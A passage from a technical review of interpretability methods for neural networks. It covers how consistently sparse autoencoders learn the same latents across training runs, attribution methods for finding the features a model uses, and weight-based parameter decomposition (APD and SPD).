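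These results do not contradict the 42%, because Paulo and Belrose used a stricter rule and SAEs twice as wide. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement, so agreement may be lower for typical SAEs.

Song and colleagues argue that every SAE study should report agreement between runs. If latents change with the seed, researchers must interpret them again after each run, and others cannot replicate an explanation built from them. Researchers who use methods such as steering and stitching also assume that others could find the same latents. Paulo and Belrose instead regard an SAE as one of possibly several useful ways to divide up activations. Song and colleagues reply that a division is more useful if its parts stay the same. Their argument is convincing for claims about individual latents, but less so for exploratory work that later experiments will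 check. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss.

### Agreement and the type of SAE

Paulo and Belrose found L1 SAEs more consistent than TopK SAEs, but Song and colleagues found the opposite. The L1 SAEs that Song and colleagues trained had many latents that rarely fired, which lowered their average consistency. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured agreement for each latent separately. In their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappeared. They call a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a direction whose similarity to it is 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5% do. The table compares several types of SAE with 16,384 latents.

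| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 SAE had the most stable latents but the worst reconstruction, so agreement alone is a poor reason to choose it. Agreement may also be a poor guide to L0. In synthetic tests, Song and colleagues found that agreement fell when L0 was too low or too high. For TopK on GPT-2, it fell steadily as L0 rose from 32 to 80. Either 32 is already high enough for this layer, or choosing L0 by agreement gives a value that is too low, which would mix features together.

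### Training on more data

Differences between runs might disappear with enough data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million, using four types of SAE and three language models. By 25 million tokens, reconstruction was generally very close to that of the 500-million-token SAE, but the latents were still changing. The table shows results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. "Same counterpart" means that matching by encoder direction and by decoder direction gave the same latent, and "strict match" also requires both similarities to exceed 0.7.

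| SAE | Tokens | Same counterpart | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| L1 | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| L1 | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

More data clearly brought the latents closer to those of the largest run, but the experiment does not show that two runs on 500 million tokens would agree. The SAEs may also have started from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe in detail, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were independent. If the SAEs did share starting weights, independent runs would probably agree less than these did.

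Gerasimov and colleagues varied the amount of data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell at first but levelled off at about 8%, so more data alone is unlikely to remove the problem. This is consistent with the theory of Ghosh and colleagues, who prove that SAEs trained on smaller and larger samples converge on the same latents, but only if the best dictionary is unique and training reaches it.

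SAEs that closely preserve a language model's behaviour can still learn different latents when training is repeated. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) trained some SAEs only to preserve the model's output, and their latents differed quite a lot between seeds. SAEs trained to reconstruct activations learned similar latents across seeds.

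### Tying directions to the data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, try to improve agreement by restricting the decoder directions. In an Archetypal SAE, each direction is a weighted average of points from the data:

D = WC

The rows of D are the latents' directions and the rows of C are the data points. The weights in each row of W are nonnegative and sum to 1. Using every activation would take too much computation, so the researchers grouped them into 32,000 clusters with k-means and used the cluster centres. A relaxed version adds a small correction of limited length to each direction.

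On DINOv2, an image model, the average similarity between matched directions was 0.54 for TopK and 0.93 for the relaxed Archetypal SAE. Explained variance was nearly the same for both, at 89.5% and 89.3%.

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) shows that this comparison was unfair. The Archetypal runs used the same cluster centres, and each latent started at one of them, so the decoders were identical before training. Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same start. Distance here is 1 minus the average similarity, so lower values mean better agreement.

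| SAE | DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 explained variance | Pythia-160M distance | Pythia-160M explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

When runs shared a starting point, ordinary SAE runs agreed with each other more than Archetypal runs did, and they reconstructed the activations better. Random starting points test more directly whether the restriction makes runs agree. On Pythia-160M, the distance between two Archetypal runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, while the distance between two TopK runs fell to 0.17.

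Cosine similarity can also overstate agreement when activations have a large mean. The cluster centres for Pythia-160M had an average similarity of 0.36 with each other, which fell to almost zero when Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation. Fel and colleagues describe such a correction in their paper, but Brzozowski and Chung did not find it in the public code.

Brzozowski and Chung tested only one class of images and one language-model layer, without tuning the settings. Their experiments are still strong evidence that the original score does not show independent runs converging. They recommend plotting the distance between runs throughout training, because if it starts at zero, it cannot show that the runs converged.

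Archetypal SAEs may also detect known objects more accurately. When Fel and colleagues combined known objects into single images, the best archetypal SAE latent for each object detected it with about 95% accuracy, compared with 81% to 83% for TopK SAEs.

### Making the codes agree

Even SAEs with identical dictionaries can produce different codes, meaning that different latents are active on the same input. For example, suppose two SAEs both learn the three arrows at 120 degrees and allow negative activations. On some inputs, one SAE could use latents 1 and 2 while the other uses latent 3, and both would reconstruct the input perfectly.

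Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore measure how well codes agree between runs, as well as dictionaries. After matching the latents, they divide the number active in both runs by the number active in either. If latents 1, 2 and 3 are active in one run and 2, 3 and 4 are active in the other, the score is 2/4 = 0.5.

They make three changes to a TopK SAE:

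- Two-signed latents can have negative activations, and the SAE keeps the k activations with the largest absolute values. One latent can then represent both a direction and its opposite.
- A conditioning penalty discourages overlap between latents that are likely to be active together. For each input, it takes the 2k latents with the strongest responses, adds up the squared similarities between each latent and every other, and divides by 2k. For just two latents with similarity ρ, this gives ρ².
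- A multistep encoder revises the code five times. Each step uses the previous code as well as the activation, so the encoder can correct for overlap between the latents it has already chosen.

The table shows the effect of adding these changes one after another. Dictionary agreement is the average similarity of matched directions.

| SAE | Synthetic: dictionary | Synthetic: codes | Synthetic: error | Pythia-160M: dictionary | Pythia-160M: codes | Pythia-160M: error |
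|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.447 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| Two-signed | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.318 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| With penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.318 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| With multistep encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.001 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

On synthetic data, the full method is almost perfectly consistent. But the 4,096 synthetic features could have negative strengths, and an ordinary TopK SAE needs two latents to represent each such feature. The one tested had only 4,096 latents, so the data favoured two-signed latents.

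Two-signed latents also improved agreement on Pythia-160M but slightly worsened reconstruction. Adding the penalty then lowered both dictionary and code agreement. On DINOv2, the penalty raised code agreement from 0.52 to 0.59 but slightly lowered dictionary agreement. The multistep encoder had the lowest error and the worst agreement on both real models. Nelson and colleagues attribute the poor agreement to optimisation, since the encoder can produce consistent codes on synthetic data. Another possibility is that real activations do not have a unique sparse code, so a more flexible encoder finds more ways to reconstruct them.

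### Mistakes that recur

Agreement between runs is weak evidence when something else, such as a shared random seed, could have caused it. A shared seed can be easy to miss. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope used the same seed, so matches between those SAEs may partly reflect their starting weights.

Changing the seed does not remove a bias in the training objective, so absorption, for example, can recur in every run. Researchers can look for such biases by changing the sparsity rule and L0 as well as the seed. If an "animal" latent fails to fire on dogs in every BatchTopK run but fires on them in Matryoshka runs, the objective is a likely cause. Labelled probes can then show which version of the latent is right.

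Checking for recurrence can still expose some failures that interpretability scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, even though written descriptions could predict well when the latents fired.

### Correct latents that do not recur

A latent can also be correct and fail to recur. Suppose a network has 100 equally useful features and each SAE can represent only 50. If each run finds a random half, two runs share 25 features on average, even though every latent is correct. Too many latents can also lower agreement. When Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 features, recovery of the true features was 0.95 but agreement between runs was 0.77. The agreement score includes the surplus latents, which the recovery score excludes by counting only the 80 best-matched ones.

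Pooling latents from many runs can test whether each run has found a different part of the same set of features. In the example with 100 features, two runs would find about 75 different features and three would find about 88. With nine runs, only about 0.4% of a run's latents would appear in no other run. If the number of different latents keeps growing instead, the runs are either sampling from a very large set or producing artefacts.

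In Paulo and Belrose's nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a run had no match in any of the other eight, so the runs did not all draw their latents from one small common set. If every latent had the same 42% chance of recurring in each other run, this figure would be about 1.3%. Some latents therefore recur reliably, while many others almost never do. A very large set of rare features could produce this pattern, so it does not prove that the unmatched latents are wrong. Stitching the unmatched latents into another run's SAE could show whether they add information.

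Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents matter less on average than stable ones. Deleting unstable latents harmed reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions less than deleting a quarter as many stable ones. They also pooled latents from several runs and used them to build new SAEs. After brief training, SAEs built from the most stable latents explained almost as much variance as ordinary SAEs, while those built from the least stable latents did much worse. The unstable latents therefore form a worse dictionary, though some could still represent rare features.

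Runs may also find the same subspace but divide it into different latents. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 features recurred almost every time, but latents for those in the plane recurred only about 25% of the time. On GPT-2, the space spanned by one run's unstable latents accounted for much of the variation among another run's unstable latents. This is weaker evidence, because these latents spanned an effective 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, and subspaces that large overlap considerably by chance. A fairer test would compare the overlap with that of random subspaces of the same size.

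## Using attribution to find the features a model uses

An SAE may find the same direction in every run because that direction accounts for much of the variation in the activations, even if the model doesn't use it. Ordinary SAE training doesn't distinguish directions the model uses from those it doesn't, because its loss depends only on the size of the reconstruction error. Attribution helps distinguish them by estimating how much each component affects the output.

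### Directions that a model does not use

Suppose the later layers of a network depend on the activation x only through p · x. Then changing x in a direction perpendicular to p, by any amount, does not change the output. Real transformers can have such unused directions because each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, and information can stay there after the last layer that uses it.

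*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* gives a clear example from GPT-2 Small. Before layer 10, the activations vary most along a direction that mainly marks the first token of a text. Dan Braun and colleagues replaced the component along this direction, at all later tokens, with its value from other text. The KL divergence between the model's original and new outputs, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, was only 0.01. This was the smallest change for any of the 30 directions with the most variance. Yet an ordinary SAE had a cluster of 593 latents that pointed partly away from this direction, compared with 2 in an SAE trained to preserve the model's output. Some of the 593 were interpretable, so someone reading their descriptions would have had no reason to suspect them.

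More generally, the size of an error is a poor guide to its effect. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) added random vectors to activations in GPT-2 and measured the change in the model's loss. The change correlated only weakly with the vector's length and could vary by up to a factor of 1,000 depending on the vector's direction. An estimate based on the gradient usually predicted the change better, especially for short vectors added in later layers.

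### Three ways to measure a contribution

Let m be a number calculated from the model's output, such as the log probability of "is" minus that of "are". Let a be the list of latent activations on the input, and let a′ be a baseline, often all zeros. There are three common measures of latent i's contribution to m.

Ablation: m(a) − m(a with aᵢ set to a′ᵢ)

Gradient times activation: (aᵢ − a′ᵢ) × ∂m/∂aᵢ, with the gradient taken at a

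Integrated gradients: (aᵢ − a′ᵢ) × the average of ∂m/∂aᵢ along the straight line from a′ to a

Ablation measures a real effect but needs a separate run of the model for every latent. Gradient times activation approximates ablation by assuming that m keeps changing at its current rate all the way to the baseline. It takes much less compute because one backward pass gives the gradient for every latent. Integrated gradients take more compute than gradient times activation because they need the gradient at several points along the line.

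All three agree if m is linear, but they can differ greatly when it isn't. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate this with a small network whose output is

output = min(z₁ + z₂, 1)

When both inputs are 1, their sum is 2 and the output is saturated at 1. A slight change to either input has no effect, so both gradients are zero. Ablating either input alone leaves a sum of 1, so the output doesn't change. But ablating both reduces it to 0.

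Integrated gradients averages each input's gradient as both inputs rise together from 0 to 1. When both equal α, the output is min(2α, 1), so each gradient is 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 after that. Each input's average gradient is therefore ½.

| Method | z₁ | z₂ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Integrated gradients always sum to the total change in m between the baseline and the input, because they add up the changes along the line. But the values of 0.5 depend on moving both inputs together. If z₂ stayed at 1 while z₁ rose from 0, the output would be 1 throughout and z₁'s attribution would be 0.

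Gradients can also exaggerate a contribution. If the output is ReLU(x − 10) and x is 10.1, the output is only 0.1, but gradient times activation gives x an attribution of 10.1. Integrated gradients and ablation both give 0.1.

Integrated gradients can also miss an input that matters when the output needs both inputs. Suppose the output is min(z₁, z₂), with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 2. Along the straight line from zero to this point, z₁ is always smaller, so it gets all the credit. But ablating either input removes the whole output, which shows that z₂ matters too. A sensible approach is therefore to use gradients to narrow down the candidates, then ablate the important ones individually and in groups.

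The result also depends on the baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing one by asking what to measure differences against. Setting a latent to zero removes it entirely, while setting it to its average removes only what distinguishes this input from others.

### Ranking the latents of a trained SAE

The simplest use of attribution is to rank latents after training. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this for Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They trained SAEs on the outputs of its attention and MLP blocks and on its residual stream. They then wrote each activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error term, which let them treat every latent and every error as a component of the model.

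The researchers mainly tested subject-verb agreement. They used pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and defined m as the difference in log probability between the two verb forms. They estimated how much m would change if a component took its value from the other prompt, and kept the components with the largest effects. They estimated the effects of connections between components in the same way. The result is a circuit, a small part of the network that is meant to explain the behaviour.

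Gradient times activation was accurate for most components but underestimated effects in the first MLP block and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients, with ten points along the line, were much more accurate there.

To check a circuit C, the researchers fixed every component outside it at its average value and calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the full model's average score and m(∅) is the score with every component fixed. A circuit that explains everything has a faithfulness of 1. Fewer than 100 components gave a faithfulness above one half, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to reach one half. Ablating a few of the circuit's components also eliminated the model's ability to do the task, while it took hundreds of neurons to do the same.

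These comparisons are biased toward the latents, because a single error term can contain everything an SAE failed to represent. The errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model. Neurons also may not be a worse starting point, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) claims that they give sparse circuits.

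Circuits small enough to read can leave out much of the model's computation. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", the researchers examined a circuit of 86 components. Some latents detected whether the subject was singular or plural, some detected the start of a phrase or clause describing the subject, and others promoted the matching verb form. This is a plausible account of how the model selects the verb form, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21.

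Marks and colleagues also used attribution to correct a classifier. They trained it to distinguish professors from nurses on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person then marked the latents in the classifier's circuit that seemed irrelevant to profession, and the researchers ablated those latents. On balanced data, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. The classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Accuracy for the worst combination of gender and profession rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, and retraining raised it to 89.0%.

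This is strong evidence that the ablated latents carried gender information that the classifier used. It is weaker evidence about whether each latent was a single feature, because removing the whole set works equally well however the information is divided among the latents.

### Training on the model's output

Ranking comes too late if the SAE has already spent its latents on directions that don't matter. Braun and colleagues therefore changed the training loss. Their end-to-end SAE replaces the activation with its reconstruction, runs the rest of the model, and minimises

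KL(ŷ, y) + λ Σᵢ aᵢ(x)

where y is the model's original output distribution and ŷ is the distribution after the replacement. The language model's own weights stay fixed. This loss contains no term for reconstructing x, so the SAE can leave out any direction that does not affect the output.

The drawback is that the reconstruction might produce similar predictions by giving later layers activations they would never normally receive. Braun and colleagues found that the activations in later layers were indeed much further from the originals than with an ordinary SAE. They therefore tested a second version that also penalises reconstruction errors in every later layer. The table compares three SAEs on layer 6 of GPT-2 Small that raise the model's loss by similar amounts.

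| Training objective | L0 | Latents in use | Increase in model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct this layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Preserve the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Preserve the output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Both new objectives needed at most about half as many active latents as the ordinary one. Training with them took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but giving the ordinary SAE more data or more latents did not noticeably close the gap.

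The second version is better for finding features. SAEs trained only to preserve the output learned quite different latents with different seeds. Evidently, many sets of directions can produce nearly the same predictions. With the penalty on later layers, the latents were similar across seeds, and later activations stayed about as close to the originals as with an ordinary SAE.

Training on the output also changes where splitting occurs. The ordinary SAE had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "directed by", while the second version's latents fired on "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts. But the second version split more on the token that separates documents, with a cluster of 48 latents that mostly fired on this token, compared with 2 in the ordinary SAE. Overall, latents in the ordinary SAE were slightly closer to their nearest neighbours, by 0.04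 in cosine similarity. The new objective therefore seems to reduce splitting that doesn't help the output, without removing the incentive for splitting that does.

### Choosing active latents with gradients

Gradient SAEs, which Olmo and colleagues developed, keep the ordinary reconstruction loss but change which latents can fire. Instead of the k latents with the largest activations, as in TopK, a Gradient SAE keeps the k with the largest values of

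zᵢ × (1 + β |dᵢ · g|)

where zᵢ is the latent's activation before selection, dᵢ is its decoder direction and g is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to x. The chosen latents keep their original activations. Suppose two latents have activations of 3 and 2, and β|dᵢ · g| is 0.5 for the first and 3 for the second. Their scores are 4.5 and 8, so the second has priority even though it is less active. The researchers set β to 100,000, but typical values of |dᵢ · g| were only 0.00002 to 0.00003, so the gradient term usually multiplied an activation by about 3 or 4.

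On GPT-2 Small, Gradient SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs and preserved the model's predictions slightly better. With 32 active latents, 34% of Gradient SAE latents were dead, compared with 43% for TopK. The researchers also added latents' directions to the model's activations and measured the change in probability of the output tokens that each direction pointed towards most. The average increase was over five times as large for Gradient SAE latents as for TopK latents, mostly because fewer of them had no effect. Human raters found the two kinds of latent about equally interpretable.

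The steering result is good evidence that the method finds more directions with a direct effect on the next token. But a latent can be important without promoting particular tokens, for example by carrying information about where the subject of a sentence is, which a later layer uses. Such a latent would score low on this test.

The gradient depends on the actual next token, which the model has not seen yet. The choice of latents can therefore carry information about that token, and this might explain part of the improvement in predictions. Measuring the SAE's performance with gradients that do not use the true next token would test this.

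The method also does not clearly reduce splitting. Latents in Gradient SAEs were on average closer to their nearest neighbours than those in TopK or end-to-end SAEs. The model was also more sensitive to the directions of closely packed latents. The average of |dᵢ · g| rose from 0.000021 for the most isolated latents to 0.000029 for the most tightly packed, whereas for TopK it rose only from 0.000022 to 0.000024. Olmo and colleagues leave open whether this crowding is harmful splitting. The crowding resembles the cluster for the document separator, and both results suggest that rewarding influence draws latents towards influential directions.

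### Keeping a core of influential latents

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, by Cristina Martin-Linares and Jonathan Ling, uses attribution to decide which latents survive from one training run to the next. It starts from a Matryoshka SAE, whose nested dictionaries help to protect general latents from absorption. Each round has three steps:

1. For every latent in the smallest nested dictionary, calculate |aⱼ × (dⱼ · g)| on a sample of tokens, with dⱼ scaled to length 1. The latent's score is a high percentile of these values, such as the 99th.
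2. Rank the latents by score, and keep the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total. This set is the core.
3. Start a new SAE with the core's encoder directions, and freeze them. Reset everything else, including the core's offsets and decoder directions, and train again.

For example, if four latents had scores of 50, 30, 15 and 5, the first three would form the core, because the first two account for only 80% of the total. Using a percentile keeps one extreme token from deciding a latent's score, but it also excludes rare latents. A latent that fires on fewer than 1% of tokens has a 99th percentile of zero, however much it matters on those tokens.

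The researchers ran seven rounds on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 latents and 500 million tokens of text. The final core contained the 197 latents selected in both of the last two rounds. Few latents carried over between rounds when the target number of active latents was 80 or below, but many did at 160 and 320. Training collapsed at 640.

To check that the core was useful, the researchers trained one SAE with the 197 directions as its core and another with 197 random directions. The second SAE gradually stopped using the random directions, while the first kept using its core. But random directions are a weak control. A comparison with 197 frequently active latents from the original SAE would show whether attribution selects better latents than frequency alone.

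The core's stability is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent runs, because each round inherits the frozen encoder directions and they always reappear. The procedure tests only whether they still rank highly after the rest of the SAE has changed. Even if they do, a latent's threshold and decoder direction can change between rounds, so the same encoder direction may have a different role.

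Martin-Linares and Ling then used the core to train new SAEs at several sparsity levels. The new SAEs did better than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several SAEBench tests, most clearly on absorption and RAVEL, but their automated interpretability scores fell sharply at the lowest L0 values. The core latents did not count towards the sparsity limit, which could have given the new SAEs an advantage, but a version that did count them showed similar trends.

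### Swapping one attribute at a time

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) checks the effects of latents by intervening on the model. It uses five kinds of subject: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each kind has several attributes, such as a city's country, language and continent.

Suppose a method claims to have found the continent feature. The researchers run the model on "Paris is in the continent of", but replace the value of this feature with its value from "Tokyo is a large city". The model should now answer "Asia". They then make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". Two scores record how often each succeeds:

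Cause = the share of tests in which the target attribute changes to the new value

Iso = the share of tests in which another attribute keeps its old value

Disentanglement = ½ × (Cause + Iso)

Replacing the whole activation tends to change every attribute, which raises the Cause score and lowers the Iso score. The table gives average scores on Llama2-7B, for subjects and for prompts that were not used to train the methods.

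| Method | New subjects | New prompts | Training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task distributed alignment search | 60.1% | 65.6% | Results of swaps |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5% | 57.3% | Results of swaps |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% | Attribute values |
| SAE | 48.6% | 46.8% | None |
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% | None |
| PCA | 39.5% | 39.1% | None |

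After fitting PCA and the SAE, the researchers used labels to choose the components for each attribute. Distributed alignment search learns a subspace directly, by adjusting it until swapping its contents changes the target attribute. The multi-task version also trains the subspace to leave other attributes unchanged.

The SAE beat PCA but scored slightly below the roughly 50% that an edit with no effect would get. This is a poor result, though the test put the SAE at a disadvantage. The edit replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, so any information lost in the reconstruction could damage unrelated answers. The best supervised method was also trained on the same kind of swap that the test measures. That method's higher score shows that Llama2-7B has subspaces that separate some attributes better than the SAE's latents did, but finding them required knowing the attributes in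 advance.

A perfect score may be impossible. None of the five supervised methods could fully separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, although language and continent were separable. The model may store the difficult pairs together, or a change in one may legitimately imply a change in the other, as when someone who learns that Paris is in Japan should probably revise their guess about its language.

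More recent SAEs score higher on SAEBench's version of RAVEL, but the higher scores are hard to interpret because Korznikov and colleagues' baseline with nearly fixed random directions did about as well on Gemma-2-2B as their trained SAE. Jin and colleagues found that C2R scored about the same as BatchTopK, despite its lower absorption. This may be because RAVEL can use several latents for each attribute. If "continent" has split into several latents, swapping them together can still work. RAVEL therefore tests whether a set of latents isolates an attribute, and a good score does not show that any single latent matches that attribute.

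### Accurate scores for the wrong latents

Attribution shares this limitation because it can only score the latents it is given. In the earlier animal example, let the model's output be p · x, so that it depends on whether the input is an animal but not on whether the animal is a dog. When the input is a dog, the activation is p + c.

A faithful dictionary has latents with directions p and c, both active at strength 1. Their contributions are p · p = 1 and p · c = 0, so attribution correctly identifies "animal" as the feature in use. In the absorbing dictionary, only the latent with direction p + c is active, and its contribution is p · (p + c) = 1. Anyone who reads this latent as "dog" will wrongly conclude that the model uses the dog feature, even though the latent's score is exactly right. Ablation and integrated gradients give the same scores, because the output is linear.

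Splitting can also hide an important feature in a ranking. Suppose a general feature contributes 1 to the output on 10% of inputs, for an average of 0.1. If ten latents each cover a tenth of those inputs, each has an average contribution of 0.01. An unrelated latent with an average of 0.03 then ranks above all ten, although together they contribute more than three times as much. A cut-off at 0.02 would remove the general feature from the circuit.

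Some checks can reveal these two problems, although better attribution formulas cannot solve either. A researcher with a labelled probe for the suspected general feature can test directions as well as latents. Chanin and colleagues did this by ablating the "short" latent with and without its first-letter direction. Without labels, a researcher can add up the contributions of latents with similar directions before applying a cut-off, or repeat the analysis with a Matryoshka SAE. If the important latent is "dog" in the original SAE but "animal" in the Matryoshka SAE, the original had probably absorbed the general feature.

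If error terms account for much of the effect, as in some of Marks and colleagues' circuits, the dictionary is missing something the model uses. A small error term does not rule out absorption, however, because absorption can occur without making the reconstruction worse.

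## Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

The attribution methods in the last section score pieces of activations, which are the results of a network's computation. Parameter decomposition instead tries to split the weights, which carry out the computation, into parts so that only a few are used on each input. A mechanism that promotes nouns after "the", for example, should then appear only once, however many contexts use it.

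### Requirements for the parts

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long vector. They write it as a sum of vectors of the same length, called parameter components, which should meet three requirements:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the network's weights.
- Minimality: reproducing the output on any one input takes as few components as possible.
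- Simplicity: each component involves as few layers, and as few directions within each layer, as possible.

The number of independent directions a matrix uses is its rank. A rank-one matrix has the form uvᵀ, and its effect on an activation x is

(uvᵀ)x = (v · x)u

It reads the activation along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u.

Dropping any of the requirements allows useless decompositions. Without simplicity, the whole network could be a single component. Without minimality, each neuron's weights could be a component, which brings back the problem of polysemantic neurons. Without faithfulness, the components could produce the same output as the network but compute it differently.

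Elhage and colleagues' toy model, with five features in two dimensions, has a decomposition that meets all three. Its weight matrix W has two rows and five columns, and each column is the direction of one feature. The decomposition has one matrix per feature, which is a copy of W with all columns except that feature's set to zero. The five matrices add up to W, each has rank one, and an input needs only the matrices for the features present in it. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to break up a matrix, would give at most two pieces. Splitting the weights can therefore recover more feature directions than there are dimensions.

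Braun and colleagues suggest defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. This would explain why "cat" is a feature and a mixture of "cat" and "car" is not, unless the network has a mechanism for the mixture. However, the definition depends on having a good decomposition, since different decompositions would give different features.

### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

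The first method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), has three steps:

1. Estimate each component's contribution to the output, using the gradient of the output with respect to the weights.
2. Add up the k components with the largest contributions and run the network with this sum, κ, in place of its weights, θ.
3. Adjust the components to bring the new output closer to the original one.

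As in BatchTopK, k is an average over a batch. With constants a and b, the loss has the form

‖θ − Σ P_c‖² + a · D(f(x, θ), f(x, κ)) + b · Σ λᵖ

The terms correspond to faithfulness, minimality and simplicity. P_c is a component and D measures the difference between two outputs. Each λ is a singular value (the strength of one direction) of a matrix in an active component. Since p is below 1, the last term favours low rank. With p = ½, for example, a matrix whose only nonzero singular value is 1 contributes 1 to the sum, while a matrix of the same overall size with two equal singular values contributes about 1.68.

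Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy models whose structure they thought they knew. In the model with 40 features in 10 dimensions, the components had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 with the true columns of W, but were only 93.5% as long. The smaller model, with five features, needed a special change to the attribution step.

In a harder test, a network used 50 neurons to approximate 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x), one for each input. Each function used several neurons, and each neuron contributed to several functions. APD still found a component for each function. Ablating half of the components changed the output little if the components for the active inputs were kept, but caused much larger errors if that half included them. Some components also partly computed a second function, which happened more often when the neurons were spread over two layers.

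Three problems limited APD to toy models. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network. The results depend heavily on k, and nobody knows the right value in advance for a real model. Gradient attributions can also be badly wrong, for instance when an output is saturated, so training may adjust the wrong components.

### Learned importance and random masks

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, address all three faults. Their method, SPD, saves memory by splitting each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents:

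W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ

A 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but a rank-one piece of it needs only 1,536 numbers. There can be more pieces than the matrix has dimensions, which allows for superposition.

SPD replaces attributions and k with a learned value called causal importance. A small network for each subcomponent takes the number that the subcomponent reads, v · x, and predicts an importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

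m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays whole. One with an importance of 0 can end up at any strength from nothing to full, and one with an importance of 0.95 can lose at most 5%.

Giving a subcomponent a low importance therefore means claiming that it can be weakened by any amount without affecting the output, whatever happens to the other unimportant ones. Suppose two subcomponents add 3 and −3 to an output. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as important. A test that only removed all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents together would not detect that these two matter.

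The SPD loss has four terms:

- the squared difference between W and the sum of its subcomponents
- the change in the output when random masks apply to every matrix
- the average change when they apply to one matrix at a time
- the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, which pushes importance down

The last term penalises importance rather than the size of the weights, so nothing pushes the subcomponents to shrink. On the two toy models of superposition, their cosine similarity with the true columns was 1.000, and their lengths were within about 1% of the true lengths.

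On the network with 100 functions, APD and SPD gave different decompositions of the matrix from the neurons to the output. APD split it into about 100 components, one per function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were generally important together, which Bushnaq and colleagues interpreted as one component of rank 50. They think APD's result was wrong because k was badly chosen. That is plausible, but they had been unsure of the right answer beforehand, so this matrix is not a clean test of recovery.

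A better test added an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, to the middle of the toy model with five features and two dimensions. A transcoder, which imitates a layer using sparse latents, could split this simple map into ever narrower pieces. SPD could use up to 20 subcomponents per matrix but used only two for the identity matrix and five for the features. APD failed on this model.

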